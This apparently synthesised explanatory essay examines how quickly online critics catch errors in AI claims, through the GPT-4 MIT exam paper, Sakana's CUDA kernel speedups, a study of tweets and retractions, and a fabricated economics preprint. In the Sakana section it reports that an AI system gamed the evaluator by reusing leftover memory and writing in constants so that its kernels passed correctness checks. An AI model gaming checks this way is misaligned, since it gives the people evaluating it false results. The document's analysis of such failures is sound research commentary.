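# Rapid Public Critique of AI Claims: Does It Correct Errors, and What Does It Do to Trust?

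## What is rapid public critique, and what would it mean for it to work?

Rapid public critique is criticism of a research or product claim, posted on social media, a blog or a forum within hours to weeks of the claim and without editorial review. Much of the checking of AI claims happens this way. When a company announces that its new model beats the others, or a university group posts a paper on what models can and cannot do, people may rerun the code and dispute the charts the same day. The critics include researchers at rival laboratories, students, engineers and hobbyists. Nobody appoints them, and the people they criticise have no duty to answer.

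### How a claim travels

An AI claim usually starts as a preprint, a benchmark table or a company post. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review. In peer review, other specialists, usually anonymous, read a paper and advise an editor or a conference committee on whether to publish it. Most AI preprints go to arXiv, a free repository that has run since 1991 and held about 2.6 million papers in late 2024 (Rao, Young and colleagues, 2024). Preprint servers post papers without checking whether they are right. They do screen for things like plagiarism and offensive content, and they typically post a paper within a few days, according to *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of preprinting among computing researchers.

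A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare AI systems. A single score can change the direction of a whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the deep learning boom to 2012, when an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a test of image classification. Scores can also mislead. Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to test questions or answers in training or in its prompt, so that its score overstates its ability.

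AI companies often include benchmark charts in their posts, and for a large release they may also publish a system card, their own report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. They don't need approval from a journal editor or conference committee to publish either the post or the system card.

The claim then spreads as the authors write a thread, colleagues repost it, and newsletters and journalists shorten it. Qualifications that appear late in the paper tend to be left out. Criticism follows if somebody looks closely enough. In 2023, for example, critics responded within days to a preprint reporting that GPT-4 had achieved a perfect score on MIT course questions. The authors may concede, dispute the point, post a new version or say nothing.

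The record changes last, and only sometimes. It is the permanent literature: papers, errata (short notes that correct an error), retraction notices, and the citations that later work relies on. A retraction is a formal notice that readers should not rely on a published paper. *Amending the Scientific Record*, a publisher's guide, reproduces the definition from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals. COPE reserves retraction for work so flawed that its findings are unreliable.

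arXiv's nearest equivalent is withdrawal, and it is a fairly gentle one. Under the rules in *Withdrawing an article*, the author gives a public reason, and arXiv adds a new version, marked as withdrawn, with no paper to download. The earlier versions stay up in full, under a banner. The biology server bioRxiv goes further: since 2023, as bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) explains, it has put the word "Withdrawn" in the article's title as well as across the PDFs of every earlier version, so that a reader who arrives from a search engine sees it too. A company's chart has no such machinery behind it. The company can edit the post, delete it or leave it alone.

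### Why AI leans on informal criticism

Part of the reason is timing. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that more than a quarter of submissions to ICML 2023, a large machine learning conference, were on arXiv before the submission deadline, and more than half were there before authors received their reviews. Nine of the fifteen academics whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed called preprinting a community norm. That sample is too small to show how common preprinting is, but one interviewee said that the main language-processing conference had dropped its ban on preprinting or tweeting about a paper in the months before submission. The handbook of NeurIPS, another of the largest conferences, also permits preprints and social media posts during review, and warns only against "aggressive advertising" (NeurIPS, 2026). So for weeks or months, public critique is the only outside review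 that a reader could consult.

Rapid public critique is the only review some preprints receive. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) describes a trend in scholarly publishing generally, so an unreviewed error can enter the record through the reference lists of reviewed papers.

The other part of the reason is that errors are hard to correct after publication. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. A journal has standing editors who can act on a complaint years later, whereas a conference appoints chairs for one year's programme. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the largest machine learning conferences generally have no editorial board that could remove a flawed paper, no way to attach an erratum, and no power to make authors withdraw. Reviewers can't be expected to catch every error beforehand either, since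 NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025 and reviewers have only a few weeks to read them. A critic who finds a mistake can keep quiet, leave a comment on the review site OpenReview that few people will see, or post on a blog or social media. Schaeffer and colleagues call the last of these "digital frontier justice", and want conferences to open a track for refutations instead. They admit that their case rests partly on anecdote, and several of them have written refutations, so they are not neutral about how the field receives such work.

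Their description needs qualifying, because NeurIPS lets authors make minor changes for a short time after the conference and reserves the right to revoke a paper's published status at any time for breaches of its code of ethics. Its policy on language models, NeurIPS (2025), extends that power to unsound content and gives unverified AI-generated references as the example. An outside analysis then found invented references in at least 53 accepted papers from that year's conference. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, the statistics blogger who signs as Jessica quotes the board's reply that such references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content and that working out the implications would take much more effort. If the board hesitates to act on invented references, it is unlikely to act on an honest mistake in an experiment.

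Some conference publishers do have procedures for correcting papers. The ACL Anthology, the archive of the language-processing conferences, handles errata, revised versions, retractions and removals. Under the rules in *Requesting Corrections* (2025), staff stamp "RETRACTED" on every page of a retracted paper, strike through its title and take it off the authors' pages. PMLR, the series that publishes ICML's papers, has a more limited procedure. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, an author who wants to fix a mistake in a PDF needs permission from that volume's editor.

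Journals are slower than their rules suggest. COPE's 2025 guidelines tell editors to retract as soon as they are convinced that a paper is seriously flawed. Andrew Grey, a New Zealand academic whose complaints have led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch in *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that a notice can still take many months after the decision. Some journals take years to open an investigation. These delays are mostly from fields outside AI, but a critique posted the same afternoon looks attractive by comparison.

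### What critics aim at

Public critics of an AI claim may object that the result is wrong, that the claim overstates the result, or that outsiders cannot check the claim. Each problem requires different evidence and a different remedy, but people arguing online often treat them as the same.

A wrong result is an error in the work itself: a bug, a false step in a proof, a contaminated test set or a poorly tuned rival method. In 2020, for example, OpenAI researchers gave a supposedly exact formula for how far a language model's output shifts when it samples several answers and only the best is kept. Later authors showed that the formula is only a loose upper bound. A critic can settle whether a result is wrong with a derivation or a rerun, and the remedy is an erratum, a corrected version or a withdrawal. Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked how the correction affects the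 studies that used the formula.

An overclaim is a statement stronger than the evidence behind it, even if the underlying result is sound. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives an example: a model scores well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and people conclude that it has a doctor's expertise. The score itself may be correct. The dispute over "model collapse" also concerns a possible overclaim. Several papers predicted that generative models would degrade quickly as they trained on the output of earlier models. This follows if each new model trains only on its predecessor's output, but critics, including some of Schaeffer's co-authors, found little or no degradation when they mixed in real data. The authors have nothing to retract, but they could narrow the wording. Whether they need to depends on how one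 thinks readers understood it.

Benchmarks leave room for overclaiming. The Oxford researchers and their colleagues reviewed 445 of them and found that about half set out to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it. Without a definition of reasoning, it is hard to show that a claim about it goes too far. Only 16 percent of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, so a lead reported in the others could be due to chance.

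Some claims cannot be checked because they are too vague. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained in 2020 that InstaHide, a method for training models on private data, came with no definition of privacy, so no attack could count as breaking it. Other claims cannot be checked because the evidence is closed, as when a company reports a score but does not release the model, the prompts or the test questions. A critic can accurately call such a claim unsupported, but calling it false would also go beyond the evidence. The remedy is for the company to release what it withheld.

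Counting withdrawals mostly shows how public critique affects wrong results, and misses any effect it has on inflated or uncheckable claims. Rao and colleagues sorted the reasons given for arXiv withdrawals into ten categories. The largest was critical errors of fact or method, with 6,018 cases, about 40 percent. None of the ten categories was overclaiming.

### Six tests of a correction

A critique can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to ask separately whether it detects errors, whether it is accurate, how quickly it appears, how many people it reaches, whether the record is corrected, and what people later believe and cite.

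Detection is the share of serious errors that anyone finds. It is the hardest of the six to measure, because nobody knows how many errors there are. On arXiv, authors or administrators have withdrawn 1.3 percent of papers in the main machine learning category and 1.5 percent in computer vision, against 8.0 percent in differential geometry. This gap is not good evidence that machine learning papers contain fewer mistakes. Geometers may read one another's proofs more closely, or a broken proof may leave less of a paper worth keeping, and Schaeffer and colleagues describe voluntary withdrawal after acceptance as abnormal in machine learning even when authors admit the mistake. A better way to measure detection would be to audit a sample of papers thoroughly and check which of the errors the public had already caught.

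Accuracy is the share of criticisms that turn out to be right. Mistaken criticism does damage, since a sound paper can lose its reputation in a day. One group of critics reported that a method for defending image classifiers against manipulated inputs did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise the claim. Measuring accuracy requires a third party to decide who was right, ideally by replication, which means repeating the study with the same or new data to see whether the result holds.

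Speed should be measured in two ways, as the time until the first valid criticism and the time until the record changes. The gap between the two can be long, and even the first valid criticism doesn't always come quickly. When a team re-examined deep reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, it found that many of the claimed improvements were not improvements, and some of the prominent results it tested were six years old.

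Reach is the share of a claim's audience that also sees its correction. View counts are a poor substitute. Suppose a million people see a chart and 200,000 see the rebuttal, but only 50,000 see both. Dividing the view counts gives a reach of one fifth, but the true figure is one twentieth, because most people who saw the rebuttal never saw the chart. Small rules can lower reach further. According to *To replace an article*, arXiv's daily mailings omit revisions after a paper's fifth version, so the mailings don't announce a late correction to people who learned of the paper by email.

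Critique can change the record mildly, with a critical comment beside the paper, or more strongly, with a new version or an erratum, or most strongly, with withdrawal or retraction. Which of these counts as success depends on what is being criticized. Retraction would be wrong for a sound experiment whose abstract overstates the results. The change also has to reach readers. The ACL Anthology warns that it cannot control what search engines do with its corrections, and its bound volumes still contain the original papers.

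The last test is whether people come to believe and cite something different. Schaeffer and colleagues mention Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as numbers, which has nearly 14,000 citations although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. They also mention a published critique with 2 percent of the citations of the paper it criticises. Neither number proves that correction failed. Authors may cite a paper to disagree with it or to use a part that still stands, and a critique may have changed the minds of readers who never cite it. To judge whether correction failed, one would have to read the later papers and see what they take from the original.

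Losses at each stage multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that critics catch 60 percent of serious errors, that corrections reach 30 percent of each claim's audience, and that half of the people reached change their minds. Then 9 percent of the people misled by the errors end up better informed. The figure would be higher if critics concentrated on the most popular claims, but even catching every serious error would raise it only to 15 percent.

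## How does a public critique find an error?

A critic usually needs the evidence behind a claim to show that it is wrong rather than merely suspicious. In two well-documented AI cases, the authors had published that evidence, and outsiders found serious errors within about two days. The first case was a 2023 preprint about GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and the second was a 2025 announcement by Sakana AI, a Japanese startup.

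### GPT-4 and the MIT curriculum

On 15 June 2023, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 could answer every question on a test drawn from MIT's degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. The fifteen authors had collected 4,550 questions and solutions from problem sets and exams in 30 courses. On a test set of 288 questions without images, they scored GPT-4 at 90 percent when it saw only the question, and at 100 percent after they added several prompting techniques. Co-author Iddo Drori of Boston University announced the paper on Twitter the next day, and his post got over 500 retweets in a day.

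Three MIT undergraduates, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, came across the paper that morning. They say they doubted its method within an hour and its dataset within two. They posted a critique on 17 June.

The students found that at least ten of the 288 questions could not be solved from the information given, according to a report two days later by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023). One was a "variation on problem 2", but the dataset didn't include problem 2. Another required access to an interactive terminal, which GPT-4 did not have, and a third was a statement with no question in it. An honest score therefore could not exceed 278 out of 288, or 96.5 percent, so the students knew that something had inflated the perfect score before they knew what it was.

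The prompts were part of the explanation. In few-shot prompting, an experimenter shows the model a few solved problems before the one it has to solve. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic search to pick the three questions most similar to the test question, and added them to the prompt with their solutions. This is fair if the examples differ enough from the test question. But the collection contained near-copies (14 questions in the test set were duplicates, identical or a few characters apart), which a search for similar questions easily finds. Some prompts were therefore contaminated, because they contained the test question itself with its solution.

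The students wrote a short script to see how common the problem was. For each test question, they found the longest unbroken run of characters it shared with each of its three examples, divided the run's length by the length of the shorter text, and kept the highest value. A value of 1 means one text contains all of the other. Many questions had a very high overlap.

The grading was also flawed. GPT-4 marked its own answers by comparing them with the official solution, so a misunderstanding that led it to a wrong answer could also lead it to pass that answer. When an answer failed, the program tried a different prompt. The code that 新智元 reprinted allows up to five graded attempts under each of three "expert" personas, or up to fifteen per question. One of the retry prompts included a statement that the previous answer was incorrect. The students compared this to an exam in which someone with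 the answer sheet tells you whether you are right and lets you keep trying until you are. Multiple-choice questions made up 16 percent of the test set, and on a question with four options, guessing a different option each time guarantees a correct answer by the fourth try.

AIM, an Indian technology outlet, had faced the same choice a few months earlier, when it gave GPT-4 India's civil service exam. Its staff noticed that they could eventually get correct answers by rewording the questions, but they counted only the first responses.

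In one function of the MIT code, the programmers had swapped two inputs, so they told GPT-4 that it was the exam question and asked it to answer the name of an expert. Unlike some of the others, this mistake is very unlikely to have raised the score, but it suggests that nobody had read many of the outputs closely.

### What the regrade found, and what retries are worth

Chowdhuri and the other students then reran the simplest version of the experiment, in which GPT-4 sees the question without any examples, and had people grade the answers. GPT-4 answered about 58 percent of the first 96 questions correctly and about 32 percent incorrectly. The remaining questions were invalid or had mostly correct answers. The students warned that the grading was unfinished, that they had not double-checked it, and that some of it came from volunteers with PhD-level expertise who had contacted them after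 the first post. They put the spreadsheet online and invited corrections.

The 58 percent should be compared with the 90 percent that Zhang and colleagues reported for GPT-4 without any help, not with the famous 100 percent. With 96 questions, chance alone could move the score by about ten points either way. Even if every doubtful answer were correct, the score would be about 68 percent. This version of the experiment had no examples that could leak a solution, so most of the gap probably came from the grading. GPT-4 seems to have graded its own answers generously, though the 96 questions may also have been harder than the rest, or the rerun may have differed from the original in some way.

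Some arithmetic shows how much retries can do. As an illustration, assume that each attempt is independent of the others, and that a grader who holds the answer stops the process at the first correct response. A model that is right with probability *p* on each try passes a question within *k* tries with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model is right 58 percent of the time and has four tries at a question, its chance of being right at least once is 1 − 0.42⁴, or about 97 percent. On a 288-question test, it would fail about nine questions. With fifteen tries, it would almost certainly fail none.

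Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that misinterprets a question once tends to misinterpret it again. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) tested GPT-4 on questions from 50 courses at the Swiss university EPFL. GPT-4 answered 65.8 percent of the questions correctly on average across eight prompting strategies, and at least one strategy produced the correct answer for 85.1 percent. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been above 99.9 percent. Retries still added about 19 percentage points, a large gain.

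Retries also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 5 percent of bad answers, again independently each time. On a question with no answer, the model then has a 54 percent chance of passing at least once in fifteen attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁵). This may be how the model got credit for such questions, although nobody has shown that it was.

### Nine days to withdrawal

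On 24 June three of the paper's MIT co-authors, the professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, published a statement saying that Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors and "despite having been told of problems that should be corrected before publication" (quoted by the technology news site Wccftech, 2023). According to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarises an article in the Chronicle of Higher Education, Solar-Lezama also said that MIT's instructors had not permitted the use of their course materials, although Drori had assured him that they had.

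Drori withdrew the paper from arXiv the same day. The first public criticism had taken two days and the withdrawal nine, which is fast. But the statement complicates the idea that outsiders caught what insiders had missed. If it is right, some of the listed authors already knew of problems, and the students added public evidence that was hard to ignore.

The stated reason for the withdrawal, in the comment on the arXiv page, is a lack of permission to release the data and the model trained on it. The comment doesn't mention an error. Anyone who sorts withdrawals by stated reason, as Rao and colleagues did, would probably not count this one as a correction of a scientific mistake.

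The professors ended their statement with "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." The students had been more careful, saying only that the paper had failed to show that a language model could pass MIT's courses and leaving open whether one could. Their claim has held up better as a statement about language models in general. An MIT committee has since described AI as upending the problem set and the take-home exam. The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* reports the committee's finding that AI can give credible responses to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum. The 2023 paper's evidence was still bad, regardless of what later models could do.

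### Sakana's hundredfold speedups

David Ha, a former Google Brain researcher who posts as "hardmaru", was one of the people who complained about the MIT paper. He was shocked that machine learning experts had promoted a score of 100 percent without suspicion. Twenty months later, he was chief executive of Sakana AI when it announced a similar kind of result.

The result concerned kernels, the small programs that do AI models' arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs). Programmers write kernels for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, but few can write fast ones. Most researchers rely on the kernels that come with PyTorch, a standard software library. Sakana's "AI CUDA Engineer" used language models to translate PyTorch operations into new CUDA kernels, then to mutate and recombine the fastest ones over many rounds. Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer"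 Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company claimed its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. Gains on whole models were much smaller, and one image-recognition network ran 1.24 times faster. Sakana published a paper, a leaderboard and an archive of more than 17,000 kernels.

The Japanese press covered the announcement on 20 February 2025. Users on X began running the kernels and could not reproduce the speedups. According to a single user's post, an Nvidia engineer was pointing out mistakes within an hour. By 22 February Sakana had admitted the problem and apologised. In its statement, Sakana credited a user called @main_horse with testing the kernels and discovering that the system had found a way to "cheat". The statement is reproduced on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), a Japanese wiki page that collects reactions.

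To score a kernel, an evaluation program runs it and the PyTorch original on the same input, checks that the outputs match, and compares the times. Sakana said that its system had found a "memory exploit" that let some kernels avoid the check. Another X user, Kyo Takano, suggested that the kernels were likely reusing the result of the previous computation. If the evaluation program runs the PyTorch version first and doesn't clear the memory afterwards, the correct answer is still there. A kernel can then use that memory as its output, do little or no work, and pass the check with a very short time.

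People on X disagreed about how much blame the company deserved. Takano thought a flaw like this could only be discovered afterwards, and defended the researchers against accusations of lying. Shane Gu, another commenter, complained that Sakana had announced the result without doing even intuitive tests. Nothing suggests that anyone lied, but the evidence mostly supports Gu. Halfacree's original article, written before the admission, mentions that Sakana had thrown out some early results because the system was reusing output from an earlier PyTorch run. So the company knew about this type of exploit but missed another instance of it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had also warned on 14 February that about 40 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana used, were faulty.

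The company promised a revised paper. Ha soon said that preliminary results put the true gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which links to a Nikkei Asia report. That would make the kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast as PyTorch's, not 10 to 100 times as the company had claimed. In September the same six authors published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran an optimization system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times when they removed the nearly 90 tasks they judged compromised.

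In one of their examples, the program must multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal. The quick way is to scale each row by a single number. The benchmark's PyTorch version did the full multiplication, zeros included, so a sensible kernel ran 51 times faster. That kernel gives the right answer and the speedup is real, but it only reflects how inefficient the PyTorch version was. Diagonal multiplication was also among the biggest speedups in the February announcement, at about 57 times.

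The other task ends with a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. Here the list had only one number, so the result was always 1, whatever the earlier steps produced. The kernel wrote in that constant and scored a 124-fold speedup. It passes the test without depending on the long calculation that the benchmark's designers meant to time.

Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel with several inputs and starting conditions. Their best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch on this benchmark in the forward pass, the computation that turns a model's input into its output. They largely blame KernelBench for the inflated speedups, which is fair for these two tasks but less fair for the memory exploit. Sakana itself traced that exploit to the evaluation code in its February statement and said it had since fixed its testing program.

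### What made these claims checkable

In both cases, the authors had released what critics needed to check their claims. The students had the MIT questions, prompts and grading code, and they could rerun the experiment by querying GPT-4, even though the model itself was closed. Sakana's critics had the kernels. Without these materials, the critics could have said only that the results looked too good, and the authors could have replied that the system was just very good. The MIT authors, however, did not have permission to release the data that the students used to check the paper.

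The decisive tests also took little work. Anyone could read ten questions or compare strings of text, and anyone with a suitable GPU could time a kernel. Public critics are therefore well placed to show that a number is wrong, but finding the correct one takes far more work, and they rarely have the time or money for it. The students could show in a day that 100 percent was wrong, but when they published their own figure of 58 percent, they had graded only a third of the test set, with outside help. X users discredited the hundredfold speedup in about two days, but the figure of 1.49 came from the company seven months later.

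Finally, the numbers looked wrong to people who knew the subject. Large sets of real exam questions usually contain a few mistakes, so a perfect score is odd. So is a hundredfold speedup over PyTorch, which is already hard to beat. To catch implausible speedups, Hari, Balaji and colleagues at Nvidia have since calculated the shortest time in which a chip could physically complete each task (*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, 2026). If a task has to move 3 gigabytes of data and the chip can move 3 terabytes a second, the task needs at least a millisecond, and a kernel that finishes in a tenth of that has skipped some of the work. They also use a language model to review the code, because a kernel can skip work and still take longer than the minimum. They found that without such checks, their reported speedups would have been inflated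 by up to 1.9 times.

A result inflated 1.9 times is much harder to spot from outside than one inflated a hundred times. An inflated exam score is also harder to spot when it is less extreme. Zhang and colleagues also reported 93 percent for GPT-4 with the few-shot examples alone, before they added the retries. If they had never added the retries, the prompts would still have leaked the same solutions, but the students might never have opened the dataset.

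## How often is public criticism right, and what does it miss?

People remember the MIT exam paper and Sakana's kernels because the critics were right. Such cases make public criticism look more reliable than it is, since people forget mistaken attacks and nobody writes up an error that no critic noticed. A fairer test would take a set of papers, some bad and some apparently sound, and look at what people said about each before anyone knew whether it would hold up.

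In *Can social media provide early warning of retraction?*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a test much like this one on journal articles. Their data come from science in general, not AI research, and they measured whether criticism predicts retraction, which is not quite the same as whether the criticism is right.

### Critical tweets before a retraction

The researchers started with 2,387 articles from 2019 that journals later retracted. Only 712 of them (29.8 percent) had received any original tweets before the retraction. The researchers matched these with unretracted articles from the same journals and year that had similar numbers of tweets, so that popularity could not explain a difference between the groups. After some articles dropped out, they had 3,815 tweets about 604 retracted articles and 3,373 tweets about 668 unretracted ones.

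Two of the researchers read every tweet and marked it as critical if it expressed criticism, accusations, doubt, sarcasm or mockery aimed at the article. Among the retracted articles, 8.3 percent (about 50) had at least one critical tweet before the retraction, against 1.5 percent (about 10) of the others. Critics paid more attention to the retracted articles, but they said nothing about eleven out of twelve. If the same rate held for all 712 retracted articles that anyone tweeted about, Twitter users had criticised only about 2.5 percent of all retracted articles in advance, including those nobody tweeted about. Most people who tweet about a paper are only passing on a link, and some accounts are bots.

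It is not always clear whether a tweet is critical. On first reading, at least one of the two readers marked 403 tweets as critical, but both marked only 178 of them. They settled the rest by discussion. Zheng and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.969, where 1 is perfect, but the score is high mainly because nearly all the tweets were plainly uncritical.

This matters for the second half of the study, which tested whether three small, cheap language models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3.5 Haiku) could do the labelling. Depending on the model and the prompt, between 22 and 50 percent of the tweets the models flagged were critical according to the human labels, and the models found between 62 and 78 percent of the critical tweets. Gemini with a few examples in its prompt did best overall, at 49 and 69 percent. Measured against the second reader's first-pass labels,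 the first reader scores hardly better, at 54 and 71 percent. Newer models may do better, though no model can match the labels closely if people disagree about them this much.

The models often flagged tweets that criticized something other than the article. One tweet complained that the findings fell well short of what the news had reported. The researchers counted this as criticism of the media, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict retractions, but someone looking for overclaims would want to see that tweet.

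### What one critical tweet is worth

About five in six of the sampled articles with a critical tweet had been retracted, partly because roughly half of the whole sample had been. Outside the sample, retractions are rare, so an article with a critical tweet is much less likely to be a retracted one.

Take 100,000 articles, of which journals will eventually retract 100. At the study's rates, about 8 of those 100 get a critical tweet, and so do about 1,500 of the other 99,900. An article with a critical tweet therefore has about a 0.6 percent chance of retraction. Now take 1,000 articles from a much less reliable source, of which journals will retract 100. Again about 8 of the bad ones get a critical tweet, but so do only 13 or 14 of the others, and the chance of retraction is about 38 percent. In general, if *p* is the chance of retraction before anyone has looked at the tweets, the chance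 after a critical tweet is

0.083*p* / (0.083*p* + 0.015(1 − *p*))

| Chance of retraction beforehand | After a critical tweet | With no critical tweet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.6 percent | 0.09 percent |
| 1.3 percent | 6.8 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 10 percent | 38 percent | 9.4 percent |

The rate in the first row is already high for science as a whole. Haunschild and Bornmann (2021), in *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?*, cite a count of 5,566 retracted papers from 1998 to 2017, or 0.02 percent of a large citation database. The middle row uses the share of machine learning papers on arXiv that authors or administrators have withdrawn. That row is only an illustration, because tweets about AI preprints may differ from tweets about journal articles.

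The last column, which may be the most useful, shows that a paper's chance of retraction barely changes when nobody criticises it, because critics also stay silent about most bad papers. A lack of criticism on Twitter is therefore very weak evidence that a paper is sound.

These figures are also imprecise, because the study included only about 60 criticised articles. Allowing for chance alone, the true ratio between the two rates could be anywhere from about 3 to 11, instead of 5.5, so the 38 percent could be as low as 24 or as high as 55.

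The ratio also averages over very different tweets, since a sneer about a "shady" journal and a precise objection to the method each count as one critical tweet. The students who criticised the MIT exam paper posted a script and a list of unanswerable questions, which a reader could check without knowing how often critics are right in general. Base rates matter most for criticism that comes without evidence. The number of critics may also help a little. Two or more critical tweets appeared for 3.6 percent of the retracted articles, against 0.6 percent of the others. But people on Twitter copy each other, so ten critical tweets may all repeat one person's opinion.

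### Why retraction is a poor stand-in for error

Journals retract papers for many reasons besides wrong results. Haunschild and Bornmann quote a 2012 analysis of 2,047 retracted biomedical and life-science papers, in which error accounted for only 21.3 percent of the retractions. Fraud or suspected fraud accounted for 43.4 percent, duplicate publication for 14.2 percent, and plagiarism, which can involve true results, for 9.8 percent. Zheng and colleagues did not separate the retractions by reason, so their 8.3 percent includes papers whether or not a reader could have spotted the flaws from the text.

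Journals also leave many wrong papers unretracted. Some of the ten or so criticised articles that were not retracted may deserve retraction, in which case the study counts good criticism as a false alarm. Others may be sound papers that annoyed people. The researchers' example is rigorous climate research attacked by people who deny climate change. Retraction would be an even worse measure in AI, because the main conferences rarely retract anything.

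A critical tweet may also help cause the retraction it seems to predict. An editor may see it and open an investigation, or it may spread until the editors feel pressure to act. In either case, the tweet and the retraction are not independent judgements of the paper.

Critics can also be right that a paper is bad without identifying its flaw, or miss the flaw altogether. Haunschild and Bornmann read tweets about three COVID-19 papers that journals retracted in 2020. People had voiced doubts about two of them soon after publication. The third was a study of whether masks block the virus, and its authors had not accounted for the limit of detection, the smallest amount of virus their test could reliably pick up. Nearly 11,000 tweets mentioned the paper. Only one tweet posted before the retraction contained the phrase "limit of detection", and it appeared the evening before, when news of the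 retraction had probably already got out.

None of these figures measures the share of public critiques of AI papers that are right. Estimating that share would require specialists to judge each objection in a sample of critiques without knowing how the dispute ended.

### The materials-discovery preprint

Public critics of AI research have missed at least one very serious problem. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student in economics, released the preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large, unnamed American company that had supposedly given its materials scientists an AI tool. The tool proposed recipes for new compounds, and the scientists chose which ones to test. Toner-Rodgers (2024) reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, which led to 39 percent more patent filings and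 17 percent more product prototypes. He also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

The paper's design made it so persuasive. He wrote that the company had introduced the tool to 1,018 scientists in three waves and randomly assigned their teams to the waves. If so, any later difference between teams with and without the tool was probably due to the tool. Economists had very little evidence of this quality on whether AI speeds up research.

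Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize in economics, called the paper "fantastic", and his fellow MIT economist David Autor said he was "floored". The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered it. In a later Wall Street Journal investigation, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Dugan and Lahart report that a witness cited the paper in congressional testimony the same month, and that it was well received at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar. Toner-Rodgers had submitted it to the Quarterly Journal of Economics, one of the field's top journals, and said on his website that the journal had invited a revision.

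The paper drew some public scepticism. Robert Palgrave, a professor of materials chemistry, questioned on Twitter how it defined the novelty of a material, which is hard to measure. He did not suggest that the study was fake.

The criticism that brought the paper down came by private email. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine learning teams at Amazon, thought the tool sounded too good for May 2022, when the company had supposedly introduced it. The only American materials companies he knew of with that many scientists were 3M and Corning, and he could not see why either would keep such a success quiet. On 5 January 2025 he wrote to Acemoglu and Autor to question the paper's academic integrity.

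The two professors looked into it and took the case to MIT's discipline committee in February. Meanwhile, Corning had complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, about the web address corningresearch.com. The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Whoever controlled the address could have sent emails that seemed to come from the company.

The public heard nothing of this for months, and Toner-Rodgers presented the paper at a materials science workshop on 5 March. On 16 May, more than four months after Elkan's email, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Toner-Rodgers had not followed MIT's instructions to request a withdrawal from arXiv, which MIT understood only authors can do, so the university had asked arXiv to mark the paper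 as withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings, and that they were speaking up because the paper was influencing debate even without formal publication.

MIT did not disclose what its review found, citing student privacy law. According to Dugan and Lahart, Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked a data-use agreement after the company wanted to pull out. Corning and 3M told the reporters that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him. The reporters concluded that he had apparently invented the whole study.

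### The warning signs

On the day of MIT's statement, the materials scientist Ben Shindel published a long list of things that should have made readers suspicious. In *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, Shindel (2025) admits that he had seen the press coverage months earlier and never opened the paper.

Some of his points need only common sense. Few companies employ over a thousand people to discover materials, and fewer still spread them so evenly across metals, polymers, ceramics and biomaterials. A company that had run such an experiment would probably publish the results itself rather than hand them to a first-year student. Nearly every result was clear and statistically significant. Even a round of layoffs fell conveniently in the last month of the data, and most of those laid off were the people rated worst in the paper at judging the AI's suggestions.

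Other criticisms require expertise. The paper scored each new crystal by how closely its structure resembled known ones. Shindel thought this calculation would be very hard for an economics student working alone, and that one scale could not sensibly cover such different classes of material. The resulting graph looked much like one in an earlier paper on drugs, where the pattern made more sense.

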